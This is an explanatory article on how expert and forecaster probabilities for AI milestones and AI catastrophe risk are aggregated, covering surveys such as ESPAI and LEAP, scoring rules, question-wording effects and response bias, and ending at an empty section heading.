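# Combining expert probabilities of AI milestones and risks for use in policy

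## What an aggregated expert probability is

An aggregated expert probability is one number, or one curve over a range of years, that an analyst computes from many experts' separate judgements about a future event. Researchers and governments use these probabilities for AI because they have no past cases to count. An insurer can work out the yearly risk of a house fire from claims records, but no such records exist for the arrival of human-level AI or for a catastrophe that AI causes.

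As of 2026, the best-known forecasts give human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by dates ranging from 2032 to 2050. One survey also has a date of 2098 for an event that sounds almost the same.

### Where the numbers come from

AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) since 2016 among people who publish at leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the newest round, which dates from December 2024 and whose results came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on that round, the answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042. HLMI means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For full automation of labor (FAOL), when every occupation could be fully automated,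 the 50% date was 2098.

The Forecasting Research Institute has run a series of monthly surveys, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), since 2025. The white paper *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the series. The panel's members are computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. Members of the public and superforecasters, people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, also answer the surveys. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the eighth wave (20 April to 11 May 2026), the median expert date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050 and the median superforecaster date was 2047.

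Researchers from the same institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022. They asked superforecasters and subject experts to forecast catastrophes and human extinction from several causes, including AI, and to debate one another before giving final answers. People cite the XPT mostly for its probabilities of disaster.

Metaculus is a public website where anyone with an account can post a forecast and revise it later. On 26 July 2026, its list of AGI questions showed a forecast date of October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900 forecasters, and August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800.

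| Panel | Answers from | Event | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| ESPAI | December 2024 | Every occupation could be fully automated | 2098 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists, if they ever do before 2100 | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 |
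| Metaculus | up to July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Metaculus | up to July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |

### Why the dates cannot be set side by side

The events being forecast differ. HLMI covers both physical and desk work, and requires the machines to be cheaper than people. LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Metaculus requires its first general AI system to pass a list of tests, including a long adversarial conversation and the assembly of a model car from instructions. Under a loose enough definition, AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of the 103 researchers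 polled by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 said that AGI exists now.

HLMI is harder than LEAP's AGI on nearly every count, yet its forecast date is eight years earlier, so something besides the definitions must affect the forecasts. The 56-year gap between HLMI and FAOL within a single survey also suggests this. Portfolio notes that ESPAI's researchers do not know why that gap is so large, though phrasing probably contributes.

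In LEAP's question, panelists forecast whether more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so the forecast is strictly about a future vote. An earlier LEAP question about scenarios for 2030 also depended on panelists' later verdicts, but the institute reported the answers as plain probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected to this. "A 23% chance of rapid progress" is a different claim from "23% of panelists will say that progress was rapid", and the institute then switched to the latter wording, according to a comment under the panel's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

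Conditions matter as much. LEAP's 2050 is a conditional forecast, a probability given on the assumption that something else happens: here, that the panel does come to agree before 2100. The median expert puts the chance of that at 80%. Given agreement, the experts' figures are 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each by 0.8 gives a rough unconditional forecast:

- by 2039: 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%
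- by 2050: 0.8 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%

A straight line between the last two points crosses 50% in about 2057. This date is approximate because the product of two medians is not in general the median of the products. A comparison with ESPAI's 2042 should therefore start from a LEAP date in the late 2050s. ESPAI's forecast is also conditional. *AI Impacts Survey*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the 2023 round's instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so the forecast does not cover a war or a ban that halts research.

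The respondents also differ. ESPAI surveys published authors, LEAP uses a chosen panel, and Metaculus relies on volunteers. The answers are combined differently as well. AI Impacts fits smooth curves to the ESPAI answers and pools them, whereas LEAP's headline figure is the median of its respondents' dates.

The answers behind an aggregate may also be out of date. ESPAI's respondents gave theirs almost two years before the results were public. LEAP's are much more recent, but they too predate the 5 November 2026 report from METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR concluded that AI development at the company Anthropic is going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly with the help of AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so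 outsiders cannot check how much weight the finding deserves. Several prominent forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, still moved their forecasts earlier. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi agrees with the direction of these updates but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of an AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and adds that different people mean different milestones by "timelines".

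### Probabilities, odds and curves

All these figures are subjective probabilities, which are degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who gives an event 20% considers it as likely as drawing the one red ball from an urn of five balls. Two people with different information can hold different probabilities for the same event without either having made a mistake.

The odds of an event are its probability p divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1−p). A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25, or 1 to 4. Odds are useful for small probabilities, where percentage points mislead. A rise from 1% to 10% is nine points and a rise from 10% to 25% is fifteen, so the second looks larger. But the first multiplies the odds by eleven, from 1/99 to 1/9, while the second multiplies them by three, from 1/9 to 1/3. The aggregate can change a good deal depending on whether an analyst averages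 probabilities or odds.

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted. Unlike the mean, it is unaffected by how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. When ESPAI's 2024 respondents gave the chance that AI leads to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio. Both figures correctly summarize the same replies, but the mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers.

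A forecast of a milestone's date is naturally expressed as a cumulative curve, which gives the probability that the milestone has arrived by each year. The curve can only rise, but it need not reach 100%, since a respondent may think the milestone will never happen. A headline year is the year the curve crosses 50%, and it doesn't show how steep the curve is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the 2023 round of ESPAI, the curve for HLMI reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. A ministry that plans only for 2047 ignores the chance of an earlier arrival, which is the most urgent part of the forecast for it. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends quoting a range for this reason, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103 that full automation of all tasks or occupations is feasible.

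### Calibration and scoring

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as her probabilities imply. For example, about one in five of the events to which she gives a 20% chance should happen. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so it does not apply to a single forecast. Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but her forecasts do not help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

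Scores deal with this by putting a number on each forecast once the outcome is known. The most common is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. For a forecast of 20%:

- if the event happens, the score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64
- if it does not, the score is (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04

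The Brier score, where lower is better, is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes. If she believes an event has a 20% probability and reports 20%, her expected score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. If she reports 0% to sound decisive, it rises to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.20, and if she reports 50% to sound neutral, it rises to 0.25. In general, with a belief p and a report q, the expected score is p(1−p) + (q−p)², which is lowest only when q equals p.

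Some plausible scores don't work this way. If the score is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.32 from honestly reporting 20% and 0.20 from reporting zero. A panel scored by that rule would have a reason to round the probabilities of unlikely catastrophes down to zero.

Forecasts can be scored only once outcomes are known, and for AI these exist mainly for short-range questions. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of such outcomes and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Forecasts for 2050 can't be scored yet, and a correct forecast of human extinction never could be, because nobody would survive to score it.

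### Uncertainty, disagreement and sampling error

An average of 30% can come from a panel whose members are all unsure and all say 30%. It can also come from a panel split between two quite different views of the world, where half the members say 5%, half say 55%, and no one believes the published number.

A respondent's uncertainty is the doubt within that one person's answer. LEAP's 2039 and 2065 reflect this kind of uncertainty. The institute reports them as the dates for a 25% and a 75% probability, so the 26-year gap between them measures how unsure experts are about the date, even assuming it falls before 2100.

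Disagreement is the spread between different people's estimates, and it is wide on ESPAI's question about extinction or severe loss of power. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* quotes the quartiles from December 2024, in which a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less, half gave 10% or less, and a quarter gave 25% or more. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything and that outsiders can hardly rely on it as they would on an ordinary scientific consensus. This is a fair warning against treating 10% as the field's common view, but a less convincing reason to set the survey aside, since a government would want to know that experts are split over a danger of this size.

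Sampling error arises because a survey reaches only some members of a group, and another draw from the same group would have given slightly different figures. Of 1,489 ESPAI respondents, 51% put the risk at 10% or higher. If they were a random sample of AI researchers, the usual 95% margin on that share would be about 2.5 percentage points either way. The same calculation gives about 8 points for the Cybernews figure of 22.3%, which came from 103 people.

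A larger panel reduces only sampling error. Quadrupling the number of respondents would halve that error, but the researchers would remain as uncertain and as divided as before. A narrow margin around a median is therefore little evidence of how well anyone knows the answer. The margin also doesn't account for the bias that arises if people who reply differ from those who don't, and only about one in ten of the people invited to take part in the 2024 ESPAI replied.

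### From the question to its use in policy

An estimate of this kind passes through several hands before it reaches a decision.

1. Researchers write a question and its resolution criteria, the conditions that decide whether the event has happened.
2. They choose whom to ask. For the 2024 ESPAI they wrote to 19,874 e-mail addresses, received 2,052 responses, and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake.
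3. Respondents state their beliefs. In ESPAI some give a probability for each of several fixed years and others give a year for each of several fixed probabilities; AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that chance decides who gets which.
4. An analyst combines the replies into an aggregate.
5. Where the event resolves, somebody scores the forecast.
6. An official or adviser sets the aggregate beside other evidence and a decision that has to be made.

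Errors from the early steps carry through to the last step, where the official usually sees a single figure without the question the experts were asked.

Policy bodies use expert forecasts for several purposes, including estimating how long regulators and developers have to solve safety problems before human-level AI arrives, and deciding which risks to address first. *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (GlobeNewswire, 2026) reports that MIT FutureTech, a research group, and psychologists at the University of Queensland asked 272 experts from 37 countries to judge 24 categories of AI risk. The study defined catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm. The experts gave 18 of the 24 categories a chance of catastrophe above 10% on current trajectories, and five remained above 10% in a scenario with cost-effective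 countermeasures. Such pairs of conditional forecasts are more useful to a legislator than a single probability because they help estimate what a policy might change.

The same study warns against merging the per-risk probabilities into one overall figure, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. For 18 risks at exactly 10% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, if the risks were independent, but 10% if they were all names for the same event. The experts' answers do not show which figure is closer to the truth. It is much safer to average many people's answers to a single question than to add up answers to different questions.

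Governments also support broader reviews, such as the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. In such reviews, a panel's probability is one piece of evidence alongside tests of AI systems.

A government assessing a rival country needs something even more specific. The ESPAI, LEAP and Metaculus questions are about whether a system exists anywhere in the world, so a date of 2042 or 2050 is equally compatible with a rival that is a month behind, ten years behind, or ahead.

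## How question wording changes the answer

ESPAI contains two questions about when machines will be able to do all human work, and the answers are decades apart. Other AI surveys show similar effects, some far larger. An official who reads a forecast without its question can therefore be wrong about the date, and sometimes about what the number measures.

### Tasks and occupations

HLMI and FAOL differ mainly in that HLMI concerns tasks and FAOL concerns occupations. Both require machines to do the work "better and more cheaply" than people. Both questions include instructions to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

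The two dates should nearly coincide because occupations consist of tasks. If machines beat people at every task, including each thing a surgeon or a truck driver does, it is hard to name an occupation that they could not take over. HLMI would then bring FAOL with it, and in any given year FAOL should be at least as probable as HLMI. The aggregates have gone the other way in every round of the survey. Grace and colleagues give the dates for the first three rounds and Portfolio those for 2024:

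| Round | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 answered the one about full automation of labor (FAOL). The survey assigned the questions at random, so the gap between the two groups' answers must come from the questions rather than from one group being more sceptical.

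The preamble may explain part of the 69-year gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume undisrupted science, so people who got the FAOL question could allow for wars, bans and economic collapse. But a disruption would have to be both very likely and very long to move a 50% date by 69 years, so the preamble is very unlikely to explain the whole gap.

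The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Before the FAOL question, respondents forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated. In the 2024 preprint of the same paper, Grace and colleagues sort these replies into categories. The most common were computer and mathematical jobs (91 answers), the sciences (77) and healthcare practitioners (56). So respondents had recently thought about a job they expected to be hard to automate when they answered the FAOL question, while those who got the HLMI question had no such prompt.

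Some respondents may also have misread the question. In the preprint, the researchers suggest, from their experience of testing it, that people may think of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks, or may assume that FAOL requires employers to actually adopt the machines. thezvi suggests, similarly, that respondents may expect people to bar AI from at least one job. The last two readings go against the instruction to think about feasibility. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report written for decision-makers, makes the same mistake when it describes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". A minister who relied on that description would take 2116 as a forecast of slow adoption, although AI Impacts had told respondents to leave adoption out.

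One of the LEAP report's authors, replying to critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that people can reasonably dispute whether automating all tasks amounts to automating all occupations. A job may involve coordinating many tasks over months, and a respondent might not count that coordination as a task. This could justify some gap between the answers to the two questions, but 69 years seems like a lot for it to explain.

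In ESPAI, AI Impacts also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level ability their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Extrapolating from the replies, AI Impacts got a median projection of 19 years, which is close to the 24 years from the 2023 HLMI question and far from the 93 years from the FAOL question. This gives some reason to think that the FAOL date is the odder of the two, but it is only a rough check, since a single area could reach human level long before machines can do everything.

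### Asking for a year or for a probability

ESPAI's two answer formats also produce different dates. In fixed-probabilities questions, respondents say how many years it will take until the chance of the milestone reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. In fixed-years questions, they give the chance that it arrives within 10, 20 and 50 years. (For HLMI the last interval is 40 years. This began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and the researchers kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable.)

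In 2023, the fixed-probabilities group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, and the fixed-years group put it 34 years away, in 2057. If respondents had a settled cumulative curve in mind, they would read points off the same curve in either format, and the answers would not differ this much. The published date of 2047 lies between the two because AI Impacts gives both formats equal weight. According to the preprint, the researchers do not know which format is more accurate.

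Misunderstanding may explain part of the difference. In the 2023 data, Grace and colleagues excluded 555 answers in which the probability fell as the period grew longer, which is impossible for a cumulative forecast. They excluded another 117 because the three probabilities added up to 100% and the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere. Many of these people had probably divided 100% among separate periods. For example, someone who gives 20% to the first ten years, 30% to the next ten and 50% to everything after that might enter 20, 30 and 50. The analyst would then read a 30% chance within 20 years when the respondent meant 50%. Because the numbers rise, such an answer can pass the filter. Any that remain in the data make the fixed-years forecasts later than respondents intended.

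Changes in forecasts over time depend less on question format than the dates themselves do. Even the fixed-years group's 2023 forecast of 34 years was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years, and the move towards earlier dates was also statistically significant among the fixed-probabilities respondents alone. But the trend can still depend on which question is asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier, while the FAOL date moved 28 years later. Any claim that experts now expect earlier or later dates should therefore specify the question they were asked.

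### Percentages and odds

The most extreme case is an experiment with members of the public, included in the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the XPT (Karger and colleagues, 2023). According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, when people stated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%, or 1 in 20. When they stated it in the form "1 in X", after seeing some examples of rare events, the median was 1 in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second. Grace and colleagues say that the respondents were college graduates and describe the experiment as one about existential risks from AI.

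The two groups differed in more than the form of the answer. According to AI Impacts, one of the examples was the chance of being killed by lightning, given as 1 in 300,000. Someone about to answer 5% would see that this makes extinction 15,000 times as likely as death by lightning, and might sensibly reconsider. She might also lower her answer just because she had seen a small number, even though it was irrelevant. The "1 in X" form may have had its own effect, because people who answer in percentages tend to think of whole numbers, and the smallest above zero is 1%, or 1 in 100. The medians do not show which effect the lightning example had, or how much the form contributed by itself.

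AI Impacts doubts that ESPAI's respondents make the same error. A researcher who believed in a risk of 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would presumably write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and those figures are unlikely to stand for tiny risks. Further thought would probably expose a mistake of this size, but researchers who have thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI give numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents. AI Impacts adds that it knows of only one such experiment, and that nobody has shown that the lower answers are more reliable.

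These are good reasons to think that the typical researcher doesn't really believe the probability is one in a million. They don't show that a researcher could defend answering 5% rather than 2% or 10%. Grace and colleagues are more guarded, saying that a similar effect might apply to their respondents, although quantitative training may reduce it. The experiment casts more doubt on the general public's answers. A government that used the 5% median in a cost-benefit calculation would get a result 750,000 times larger than if it used the other median, and the two medians alone would give it no basis for choosing between them.

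### A share of the panel or a probability

In LEAP's first wave, the Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for AI in 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. It then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as "best matching the general level of AI progress". The disputed 23% was the average expert's answer for the rapid scenario.

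The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025), shows that the report had mixed up three different questions:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The institute asked what share of the panel would choose rapid progress. The report's main text presented the answers as the chance of rapid progress, and a footnote described them as the chance that the panel would choose it.

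To see why the first two differ, take titotal's example of an expert who thinks rapid progress 23% likely. She expects the panel to recognise it with 90% probability if it happens, and to choose "rapid" by mistake with 20% probability if it doesn't. Her chance that the panel chooses "rapid" has two parts:

- progress is rapid and the panel says so: 0.23 × 0.90 = 0.207
- progress is not rapid and the panel says that it is: 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.154

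The sum is about 36%, well above the 23% she believes. The panel's errors need not be biased towards "rapid" to raise her answer. If she thinks the panel is 10% likely to be wrong whether or not the true answer is "rapid", she should still answer 28%.

When a question asks about shares, the best answer also depends on the scoring rule, and few people would work it out in the middle of a long survey. Suppose she expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. LEAP scores these answers by squared error, so her best answer is the average of the two shares, weighted by her probabilities, which is again 36%. If the institute scored by absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case.

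The published 23% is compatible with quite different beliefs about AI, depending on how an expert expected the panel to vote. If an expert with the same expectations as before answered 23%, her probability p of rapid progress would satisfy 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.23, which gives p of about 4%. If she expected 90% of the panel to vote correctly whatever happened, p would be about 16%. Her probability would be 23% only if she expected the panel to be unanimous and correct.

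The institute chose this format partly to measure how accurate its panelists are. People may well disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so a plain question about rapid progress could never be scored, but forecasts of a later vote can be scored against its result. Ezra Karger, one of the institute's researchers, also argued that the format separates an expert's own views from her view of her peers. An expert who stubbornly refuses to give up the "rapid" label can still forecast what the others will say.

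The format works well when everyone will later agree on whether the event happened. The critics' example was a question about what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. That percentage will be close to 0% or 100%, so a forecaster who gives an eruption a 30% chance minimizes her expected squared error by answering 30%, which is her probability. The difficulty arises with long, vague scenarios, on which a panel is bound to split.

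titotal accepts that some questions should be scorable but replies that one question cannot do both jobs. An expert might answer 50% because she thinks rapid progress is 50% likely and the panel will recognise it, or because she thinks the panel will choose at random. There is also direct evidence of confusion. With its scenarios the question ran to three and a half pages, with no reminder of the task at the end, and one respondent, a superforecaster, admitted that he had misread it.

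The institute had corrected its wording by early December 2025. Karger said the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, since each rests on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agreed that the rest of the report stands. Correcting the description doesn't fix the data, because nobody knows which of the three questions each respondent was answering.

### Four questions about extinction

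Some changes of wording matter much less. In 2023, AI Impacts added an example about biased AI systems to the description of AI safety research that half of the respondents saw, and this did not change the answers on how much society should prioritize that research. ESPAI's questions about human extinction also produce fairly similar results. Each respondent got one of three versions at random, and nearly everyone also judged how good or bad the long-run effects of HLMI would be.

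| Question in 2023 | Answers | Gave 10% or more | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 47% | 5% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 51% | 10% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 41% | 5% |
| HLMI turns out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 38% | 5% |

A catastrophe within 100 years cannot be more likely than one at any time, and, as expected, fewer respondents gave it a probability of 10% or more. Extinction caused by failing to control AI should likewise be less probable than extinction caused by AI in any way, since people could also use AI deliberately to kill. But more respondents gave the narrower event 10% or more. The difference is four percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of nearly five, so it may be due to chance.

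The medians make this difference look larger than it is. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 round the mean was 18.3% for the general question and 18.2% for the three versions together, so wording made little difference to the average. Respondents favour round numbers, so a median tends to jump from 5% to 10% once half of them answer 10% or more. It can double when the share giving those answers rises only from 47% to 51%. The median for the general question in the first row also rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. That rise may well be real, but the medians alone can't show how large it was.

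This agreement doesn't show what respondents had in mind. AI Impacts combined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" because it cared about any outcome that amounts to the end of humanity. It concedes that the answers don't show how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction, but sees some evidence that the share is low, since several respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster. A headline that gives 10% as the risk of extinction is therefore wrong, because the experts gave that figure for extinction and disempowerment combined.

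### Splitting an event into parts

Psychologists have a theory of why a more detailed question can produce a higher probability. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler propose that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description A has some support s(A), which is how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than its alternative B is

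P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

According to the theory, when a question splits A into parts A₁ and A₂, the combined support of the parts is at least as great as the support of the whole: s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂). Naming the parts reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked, or makes them easier to imagine. Suppose that "an AI catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "no AI catastrophe" a support of 9, which gives a probability of 10%. If the question instead mentions deliberate misuse and loss of control, and each has a support of 0.8, the total is 1.6 and the probability rises to 1.6/10.6, or about 15%, even though the respondent has learned nothing new about AI.

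Support theory also suggests an explanation for the late FAOL date. The alternative to full automation is that at least one occupation still needs people, which could happen in many ways. AI Impacts brings some of these to mind by asking about surgeons and AI researchers, and then about the last job to be automated. This increases support for the alternative and lowers the probability given to full automation by any given year. Grace and colleagues similarly mention in the preprint that thinking through specific examples might have shifted the answers. This remains a conjecture until someone tests it by changing the order of the questions.

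Craig Fox and Robert Clemen describe a related effect in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). When people divide 100% among several options, they lean towards equal shares (50% each for two options, 20% each for five) and adjust too little for what they know. The result therefore depends on how the questioner has divided up the possibilities, which Fox and Clemen call partition dependence.

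LEAP's experts may have been drawn toward splitting their probability evenly among its three scenarios, which would give each 33%. Their averages were 28% for slow progress, 49% for moderate and 23% for rapid, so they did not simply split evenly. *A major flaw* objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot, including AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots that could make coffee and unload a dishwasher. The critic wanted a lower scenario in which AI made little or no progress. One of the report's authors replied that the question asks for the "best matching" scenario, so respondents who expect less progress can choose the slow one, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true.

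A fourth option would have given sceptics a more natural answer. Partition dependence implies that it would also have lowered the percentages for the other three, even if no panelist's beliefs had changed. No number of scenarios is neutral, so the percentages for LEAP's scenarios partly reflect the institute's choice of three.

The pull towards an even split does not explain every answer in ESPAI. The fixed-years question for HLMI divides the future at 10, 20 and 40 years, which makes four periods. Equal shares would put the 50% point at 20 years, but the fixed-years group put it at 34. In the question about HLMI's long-run effects, an even split across the five outcomes would give the worst, "extremely bad", 20%, but the mean answer in 2023 was 9%. An analyst who marked down every forecast from a detailed question would therefore sometimes correct for an error that the respondents had not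 made.

### Better questions and better reports

Survey researchers can't remove the effects of wording, but they can measure them. The most useful tool is the split sample, which randomly assigns each respondent one version of a question. AI Impacts already does this with its answer formats and its extinction questions. It could use the same method to settle much of the argument about why forecasts for HLMI and FAOL differ by several decades. A random half of the FAOL respondents would get the preamble about undisrupted science. Within each half, a random half would forecast the individual occupations before FAOL and the rest afterwards. With the 774 respondents of 2023, each of the four groups would have about 190 people, which is plenty to detect a gap of that size if one of these differences causes it.

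A split sample can also help a survey fix a bad question while keeping its results comparable with earlier rounds. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical since 2016, so its forecast dates can be compared across rounds, but the ambiguities remain. It could give half of its respondents the old wording and the rest a clearer one, which would preserve the series and show how much the ambiguity affects the answers.

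Pretests catch other problems. AI Impacts asks test respondents to talk aloud while they answer, which shows how they interpret a question. This led its researchers to suspect that some people read FAOL as a question about adoption. A short check in the survey itself would reveal more. For example, after the FAOL question, respondents could say whether a job counts as automatable if machines could do it but the law forbids them to. thezvi has also asked for "clarifying questions".

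It is better to ask several short questions when a researcher wants both experts' beliefs and forecasts that can be scored. titotal proposes asking panelists for their own probability of each scenario, the chance that each scenario will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid. The institute could score the last two answers in 2030 and publish the first as the experts' opinion. For very small probabilities, researchers could separate the effects of the two changes in the XPT experiment by giving some people percentages with examples and others the "1 in X" form without examples.

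When different wordings give different answers, the report should show each result before any combined one. For example, AI Impacts has merged HLMI and FAOL into a single curve, but readers who see only the merged date cannot tell that it combines two groups of answers more than half a century apart. The exact question should also appear beside the number every time, including in a ministerial briefing. For the 2024 HLMI date, two sentences are enough: "AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone uses them for it, assuming no major disruption to science. Others in the same survey, who were asked about occupations instead of tasks, gave a 50% chance by 2098."

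## Who is asked and who replies

Two surveys with identical questions can get different answers because different people replied. An aggregate reflects only the views of people who were invited, replied, and gave answers the researchers could use.

### From the invitation list to the data

For the 2023 ESPAI, AI Impacts tried to invite everyone who had published in 2022 at one of five conferences or in one journal. Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 authors' names and found e-mail addresses for 20,066 of them; 18,459 of the addresses worked. Of the people at those working addresses, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question. The researchers then discarded about 8% of the 17,793 answers about milestone dates, mostly because they were incomplete or gave probabilities that fell over time.

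Other surveys lost participants at different stages. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed authors from two of the same conferences in 2019 and had to drop 214 of its 524 respondents because they skipped the forecasting questions. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, asked economists and AI specialists about the US economy. The survey took eight hours on average, and only 3% of the invited experts completed it.

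| Survey | Invited | Replied | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 (15%) | 2,778, minus unusable answers |
| ESPAI 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 (10%) | 1,580 |
| Conference authors, 2019 | 2,652 | 524 (20%) | 296 |
| Chicago Fed, experts only | 4,866 | 147 (3%) | 121 |

Discarding answers can bias a result too. Some ESPAI respondents wrote "never" instead of a year. Dropping these answers would have removed the strongest sceptics and made the forecast earlier, so in 2023 the researchers recorded each one as a date 100 million years away.

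The invitation list is selective, which even a 100% response rate would not fix. People who doubt that AI will amount to much are less likely to make a career of it, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field. Portfolio reports that ESPAI also probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey draws on.

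### How a low response rate can shift a median

Suppose a survey asks 10,000 researchers for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Half of them are worried about AI, and 20% of that half reply, compared with 10% of the rest, so the overall response rate is 15%. These numbers are invented.

| Answer | Invited | Replied |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,000 unworried | 300 |
| 5% | 2,000 unworried and 1,000 worried | 200 + 200 = 400 |
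| 10% | 4,000 worried | 800 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,500 |

The median answer in the invited group would be 5%, since 6,000 of them would say 5% or less. But 800 of the 1,500 people who reply say 10%, so the survey's median is 10%. The share answering 10% is 40% in the invited group and 53% among those who reply, a difference far larger than the usual margin of error.

The bias comes from the two-to-one ratio between the groups' response rates. If both groups replied at 15%, the median would still be 5%. If they replied at 40% and 80%, the overall rate would be 60%, but the median would be just as wrong. A high response rate helps only because it limits how large the ratio can be. With two equal groups and a 90% overall response rate, one group's rate can be at most 1.25 times the other's.

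The same arithmetic shows how response bias could affect the real results. In the 2024 ESPAI, 51% of respondents put the risk of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more, which is odds of 1.04 to 1. Dividing these odds by the ratio of the two groups' response rates gives the odds among everyone invited. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were only 1.1 times as likely to reply as the others, their true share would be just under 49%, and the median would fall below 10%. Even if they were twice as likely to reply, their true share would be 34%.

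### ESPAI's precautions and tests

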